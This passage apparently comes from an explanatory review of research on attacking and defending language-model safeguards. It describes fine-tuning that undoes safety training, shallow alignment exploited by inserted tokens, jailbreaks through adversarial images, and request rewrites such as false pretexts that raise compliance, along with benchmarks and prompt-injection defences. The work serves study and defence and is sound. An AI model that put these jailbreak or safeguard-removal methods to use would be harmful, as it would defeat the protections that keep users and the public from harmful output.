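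Neither result held up when the Princeton-led team of Qi, Wei and their co-authors made small changes to the tests. The RepNoise developers' code always presented the training examples in the same order. When they shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the most damaging run at two of the three learning rates did almost as much damage as the attack did to an unprotected model. TAR had lowered a model's score on multiple-choice questions about biological weapons to about 25%, the level of guessing. Repeating the original attacks with different random seeds brought the score above 60% in the most successful runs, close to its level before TAR.

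The format of the questions also mattered. An early version of TAR scored over 45% without retraining when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

The team also doubted that either method had removed the dangerous knowledge. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's biology score largely recovered after training on material its developers had meant the model to keep. TAR seemed to work partly by making the first few training steps unstable, and an attacker could avoid the instability by raising the learning rate more gradually.

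Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that such methods may still make attacks harder. They want developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard resists, much as a safe's rating may certify that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Attackers may not need to retrain the model. According to *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, current defences of this kind are shallow.

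### A wider weakness

Later research has mostly supported the finding that alignment is shallow, but it has also shown that depth is only part of the problem. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why training concentrates on the opening of an answer. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so it learns little from the later tokens. They prove that the training signal at a token shrinks as the model becomes nearly certain of that token. In their measurements, however, the model gave the right token a probability of only around 0.5, a level at which their bound guarantees nothing. The proof therefore supports the idea more than it explains the actual models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had also attributed shallowness to poor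 learning at later positions.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, connect their theory to shallow alignment by arguing that changes to early tokens get more weight because short openings are individually more probable than long ones. That argument is weak because the weights for all possible openings add up to the same total at every position. A better argument comes from another part of their formula, which implies that a token matters most while the answer could still turn out either safe or unsafe. A clear refusal or a clear "Sure" largely settles which it will be.

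The main challenge to the original account is that a safe start doesn't keep the rest of the answer safe. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal, the model could go on to give a harmful answer, even after many tokens of refusing. Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, likewise found that a few tokens inserted at any point could change whether the rest of the answer was safe. They treat shallow alignment as a special case of this wider weakness.

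The first Princeton remedy does not address this, because its examples start with harmful text and never with a refusal that later goes wrong. Both teams instead train on disruptions in the middle of an answer. Lyu and colleagues look for the disruption most likely to keep the model producing harmful text and train the model to recover from it. Mittal and his co-authors recommended this worst-case approach for security in 2024.

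After a model starts to comply with a harmful request, it seems to keep information about the harm without using it to stop. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from safe ones using the model's internal state, and the classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance after a compliant opening. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a clear signal of harm deep into an answer by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reading the model's state there. The two results are compatible, since the second paper also found little signal in the answer's own tokens.

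Several recent papers claim to deepen alignment with new training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as a standard method did. The gain persisted between tokens 20 and 100, and the model resisted prefilling better. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a high KL divergence throughout the answers of a model that reasons before replying. This is weaker evidence by itself because, as Qi and colleagues pointed out, KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change made it safer.

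Other researchers also focus on a few tokens but choose them differently. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restrains words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", wherever they occur in the answer. After fine-tuning on data that was up to 10% harmful, models from four families complied with 5.75% to 9.27% of harmful requests on one test and 13.5% to 29.5% on another.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) uses shallowness by training the model to write an explicit decision that then governs its reply. It adapts three of the Princeton team's tests and reports that repeated sampling no longer defeats the model. If this holds up, Mittal may have been too strict in calling deeper alignment necessary, although the defence presumably works only if attackers can't write the decision themselves.

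### Why harmless training does damage

None of this fully explains how training on something as innocent as maths problems can weaken refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the 2024 finding that safety depends on a small part of the model. The authors are all at Princeton, but Mittal and Henderson are not among them. In a model with billions of parameters, training for an unrelated task should almost always miss such a small target. They argue that it misses only at first. If θ* is the aligned model and g the gradient of the customer's loss, then after a short training time t the parameters have moved by roughly

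θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + (t²/2) (∇g) g

The first term may point away from the directions that matter for safety, while the second, which describes how the path bends, can point towards them. Movement in those directions then grows with t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

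The result applies only early in training and assumes that the path bends the wrong way. Springer and colleagues could not measure the bending directly because that requires too much computation, but they confirmed that safety depends on relatively few directions. They also scored how far fine-tuning had moved a model along those directions, and the score separated most damaging datasets from harmless ones. The score failed for one set of Alpaca examples and did not work clearly for LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to the model.

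Their theory helps explain why freezing parameters failed in 2024, since a fixed constraint can't adjust to a training path that curves. The curve is less of a problem for the restrained objective, which compares the current model with the aligned one at every training step. Springer and colleagues go too far in calling fragility an intrinsic property of this kind of training, given how well that objective worked on Llama 2 and Gemma.

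### Whether companies use the remedies

Qi and colleagues urged companies that sell fine-tuning to consider objectives like theirs, and named OpenAI's service as an example. There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Google or any other company has adopted either remedy, but companies rarely publish enough about their training methods to rule it out. The ideas could easily have reached Google and OpenAI, because three of the co-authors were at Google DeepMind and Qi moved to OpenAI.

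The published evidence of this work's influence is in citations. Wallace and colleagues cite the durability paper. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous material out of a model's original training data, cites both that paper and the one on shallow alignment. *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026) still described deep alignment as an open challenge.

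## Adversarial inputs, benchmarks and defences

An attacker who can't retrain a model can still choose its inputs. Security researchers had studied such attacks on image classifiers for about a decade before chatbots became popular, and Mittal's group applied much of that work to language models.

### Jailbreaking a model through an image

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that a single altered picture could jailbreak chatbots that accept images. Henderson, Mengdi Wang and Mittal were co-authors.

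Images are easier to attack than text because they are continuous. A small change in a pixel's brightness makes a small change in the model's predictions, and anyone who has the model's parameters can calculate which way to adjust every pixel at once. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so someone attacking through text has to try out substitutions. An image also gives the attacker far more possible inputs to choose from. In one of the models, a picture takes up the space of 32 tokens but has about 10^362,507 possible versions, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10^128 combinations.

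The team adjusted an image until it made a model more likely to produce 66 hateful sentences, then paired the image with other harmful requests. They tested MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both built on the open chatbot Vicuna, and a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, which they considered the most thoroughly aligned open model of the time. For MiniGPT-4, they wrote 40 harmful requests, collected ten answers to each and checked by hand how often the model complied.

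| Type of request | Ordinary image | Attack image, each pixel changed by at most 6% | Attack image, no limit on changes | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences contained no disinformation and no advice on crime, but the image weakened refusals on both. In the 2023 fine-tuning study, a few harmful examples similarly affected most kinds of request. Qi and colleagues took the idea for the attack from research showing that adjusting a model's input can work almost as well as retraining it.

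The text attack used the same 66 sentences and about 12 times as much computation, and it was less effective than the unrestricted image in every category. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that text is safer, since better search methods might narrow the gap. MiniGPT-4 was also a weak target, because it complied with about half the requests on disinformation and violence even when the image was harmless.

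The results for LLaVA are better evidence. An adversarial image made for LLaVA raised its share of toxic answers from 9.2% to 52.3% on 1,225 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's share only to 17.9%, so an attacker without the target's parameters would have had much less success. A filter that adds noise to each image and then reconstructs it neutralised the attack, but Qi and colleagues did not know whether it would stop an attacker who had planned for it.

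Qi writes on his student homepage that OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, cited the paper to underscore the emerging threat of such jailbreaks. This is accurate, but the card discusses a simpler attack. It cites an earlier workshop version of the paper for the idea of putting part of a jailbreak's reasoning into a picture, and its examples are screenshots of written instructions and visual cues, not pictures with altered pixels. OpenAI tested GPT-4V by turning known text jailbreaks into screenshots, and added a tool that reads any text in an image and passes it to a moderation filter. That tool would not catch the Princeton team's image, which contains no text.

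In the paper, Qi and colleagues write that OpenAI confirmed similar threats in private tests, that this led to new safeguards, and that the risks they found therefore extend to commercial models. The card supports the first two claims for screenshots, but it reports no test of images like theirs. Its citation of the paper is good evidence that OpenAI knew the work and took image-based jailbreaks seriously. It doesn't show that GPT-4V was vulnerable to this attack.

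### Common tests for attacks and refusals

By 2020 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which of the proposed defences worked. Many looked strong only because their inventors tested them against weak attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) set up a public ranking of image classifiers, using the same test for every model. Sehwag was one of four joint first authors, and Mittal and Chiang were co-authors.

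RobustBench ranks a classifier f by its robust accuracy:

share of test images x, with correct label y, for which f(x + δ) = y for every permitted change δ

Nobody can check every permitted change, so the benchmark attacks the classifier and counts the images it still classifies correctly. The score is an upper limit because a better attack might cause more errors. Croce and colleagues standardised the attack by using AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the classifier still gets right. They also fixed how far the attack may change each pixel. They excluded some kinds of model, including randomised ones, because standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness. The ranking also records any lower score that someone later gets with an attack designed for a particular model. In early 2021 the leading model on one popular set of small photographs classified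 92.23% of the images correctly without an attack and 66.56% under attack.

RobustBench is still the most widely used standard test of adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a newer benchmark. RobustBench ranks only models trained to resist attack, so its users can't see how much that training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. VanillaBench compares these models with ones that lack the training, and finds that the loss of accuracy has shrunk but is still substantial.

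Five of the eight researchers who created RobustBench, including Sehwag but not Mittal, later built a similar test for language models with colleagues elsewhere. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests, just over half of them new, in ten categories. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same subject, to catch defences that refuse everything. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have misused donations. The researchers also standardised the settings for running the models and published the jailbreak prompts so that others could repeat the results. Earlier researchers had often withheld their prompts.

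Unlike RobustBench, JailbreakBench has no standard attack. Chao and colleagues wanted people to design attacks for each defence, because a defence that stops old jailbreaks may fail against a new one.

The JailbreakBench team also had to decide what counts as a successful attack. This is harder for a chatbot than for an image classifier, because judging whether a reply is harmful requires some understanding of it. The team compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 examples. A judge that looked for set phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, GPT-4 90.3% and Llama 3 70B 90.7%. They chose Llama 3, which other researchers can download and run unchanged. Within two months of the first release, several research teams were using parts of JailbreakBench, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team.

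*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark from Mittal's group, tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. The team examined ten earlier collections of such requests and found that they concentrated on a few subjects. Fraud, for instance, appeared about three times as often as self-harm. The final version of the benchmark, presented at ICLR in 2025, has 44 categories with ten requests in each, four times as many categories as the 330-request test from the fine-tuning study. The team also rewrote all 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, ciphers, persuasive arguments and other languages, which added 8,800 prompts.

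Six authors labelled 7,040 replies by hand as complying or refusing. They judged replies by their content, so a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the help counts as compliance, and shallow safety alignment alone isn't enough to pass. They then used 2,640 of the labels to train automatic judges and the rest to test them. After this training, a small version of Mistral, an open-weight model, scored 81.0% for agreement with the human labels, corrected for chance. GPT-4o scored 78.9% without the training. The small judge took about 11 seconds to grade a model's answers to all 440 requests, while GPT-4o took more than four minutes.

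Xie and colleagues tested 56 models and found large differences in how often they complied with the requests. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 complied with fewer than 10%, GPT-4o with 30%, and several Mistral models with more than half. The rate for the largest Llama model rose from 12% to 35% between Llama 2 and Llama 3, while Gemini's fell from 33% to 7% between versions. Some of these differences come from company policy, so they are poor measures of how well the safety training worked. Almost every model gave legal advice, for example, but one version of Gemini 1.5 refused all ten requests for it. A developer that allows legal advice would not count those answers as failures, and the categories are narrow enough that it can exclude legal advice.

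Rewriting the requests often mattered more than the choice of model. The table gives approximate rates of compliance for three models.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| Technical vocabulary | 49% | 32% | 35% |
| False pretext | 95% | 51% | 84% |
| Marathi | 30% | 49% | 78% |
| Caesar cipher | 46% | 1% | 0% |

Llama 3 8B and Gemma mostly couldn't decode the enciphered requests in the last row, and the test counts nonsense as a refusal. GPT-4o could decode some, which made it look less safe. A low score on this part of the test may therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than recognition of the danger.

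It is less clear who uses SORRY-Bench than who uses the other two tests. The *SORRY-Bench* page in Stanford AIMS Lab's database of AI benchmarks now marks the test as saturated, which usually means the leading models score too close to the limit for the test to separate them. In the lab's sample of 7,200 human-labelled replies, eight of 31 models responded to every request in the same way. The page lists 450 requests instead of the final 440, so the label may describe an earlier version.

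### Limiting what one corrupted part can do

Benchmarks based on attacks can expose a defence's weaknesses but can't prove that it is robust. Xiang and Mittal sought to prove robustness, first for image classifiers facing an attacker who controls one patch of the image.

A classifier combines many local features, each computed from one region of the image. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier, each region is up to 483 pixels wide, so even a small patch falls inside most of them. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, found that a patch covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of the images in a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They switched to networks with much smaller regions. If a patch is p pixels wide, each region is r pixels wide and neighbouring regions start s pixels apart, the patch can corrupt a square of features at most w wide:

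w = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

With a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel regions and a spacing of 8 pixels, w is 6, while a picture 224 pixels wide has about 26 features across.

For each possible label, PatchGuard finds the patch-sized square with the most evidence for that label, ignores it and adds up the rest. If an attacker puts strong evidence into the patch, PatchGuard discards it, and weak evidence changes the total little. Xiang and colleagues prove that, in the standard setting, a wrong label's final score can't exceed the evidence for it outside the patch. This lets them check whether the correct label would win wherever the patch was.

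The defence could guarantee the right answer on 26.0% of ImageNet images when a patch covered 2% of the picture, against 14.0% for the best earlier method. This guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and the classifier got only 54.6% of them right. On an easier set with ten classes, the guarantee covered 86.7% of images.

Most guarantees of this kind rely on a fixed list of possible answers, which a chatbot doesn't have. Qi and colleagues called this a major obstacle when considering defences against their jailbreaking image. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), Xiang, Wu and colleagues overcame this obstacle for chatbots that look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Mittal was the last-named author and Danqi Chen a co-author.

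Suppose a chatbot uses five web pages to decide whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, and an attacker controls one page. Normally the model reads all five together, so a false claim or hidden instruction on one page can determine the answer. The defence has the model answer separately from each page and counts the answers as votes. If three of the four genuine pages lead to Canberra and one mistaken page leads to Sydney, the attacker can add a second vote for Sydney, but Canberra still wins by three to two, whatever the attacker's page contains.

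If the attacker controls two of the five pages and the genuine ones favour Canberra by two to one, Sydney wins by three to two. The guarantee holds only if the correct answer leads among the genuine pages by more than the number of pages the attacker controls.

Simple voting fails for open questions because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" would count as different answers. One version of the defence therefore extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough of them. The model then writes a final answer from the keywords without seeing the pages again. A corrupted page can add only one to any keyword's count. Another version, better suited to long answers, adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token after reading each page. No probability can exceed 1, so one page's influence is also limited.

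Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on two small open models, with ten pages per question, one of them corrupt. It could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. The defence did much better than these minimums against actual attacks. Hidden instructions made Llama 2 give the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one set without the defence, but to 12% or fewer with it. Accuracy without an attack usually changed little, but answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

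Both guarantees hold only under narrow conditions. PatchGuard's covers a single patch up to a stated size, not changes spread across the whole picture, as in the jailbreaking image. The retrieval guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten pages were corrupt. It also covers only questions that a single page can answer, and Xiang and colleagues leave questions that combine facts from several pages to later work. The designers need the uncorrupted input and the correct answer to calculate either guarantee, so they can report how often a defence is certain to work on a test set but can't tell a user whether a particular answer is safe. Neither defence is meant to stop a user who directly asks for something harmful.

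### Marking which text has authority

Voting needs several independent sources, but a model summarising one email has only one. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the model itself distinguish instructions from material it should only read. Tong Wu, a Princeton researcher, did the work at the video-call company Zoom, and Xiang and Mittal were co-authors. ICLR 2025 accepted the paper.

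A language model converts each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers don't indicate whether the token came from the developer, the user or a web page. Developers usually put special markers between these parts, but the signal may fade over a long text and attackers can exploit the markers. Wu and colleagues instead add a second list of numbers to every token:

input for token m = E_token[x_m] + E_source[h_m]

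Here x_m is the token and h_m is its source, which can be the developer's instructions, the user's request, outside data or the model's own answer. The model learns both sets of numbers in training. The application sets h_m according to where the text came from, so labelling a web page's text as the developer's instructions doesn't change its h_m.

The team tested the source labels against prompt injections that told the model to print the word "hacked". Llama 2 with ordinary training and special markers resisted 50.6% of attempts on average, and adding the labels raised this to 66.4%. Against the most effective attack, resistance rose from 7.2% to 40.4%, though most attempts still succeeded. When the training data included similar attacks, the markers alone gave 99.2% resistance and the labels raised this only to 99.8%. On attacks somewhat different from those in training, the labels raised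 resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%. Training on attacks therefore provided most of the protection, and the labels helped mainly where that training did not generalise.

This method comes with no guarantee. Wu and colleagues report that it offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it, and they tested only single exchanges with models of 8 and 13 billion parameters.

It is hard to tell whether Xiang has taken either approach further at NVIDIA. The retrieval paper lists NVIDIA as his affiliation, but he did that work at Princeton. NVIDIA describes his current research only in general terms.
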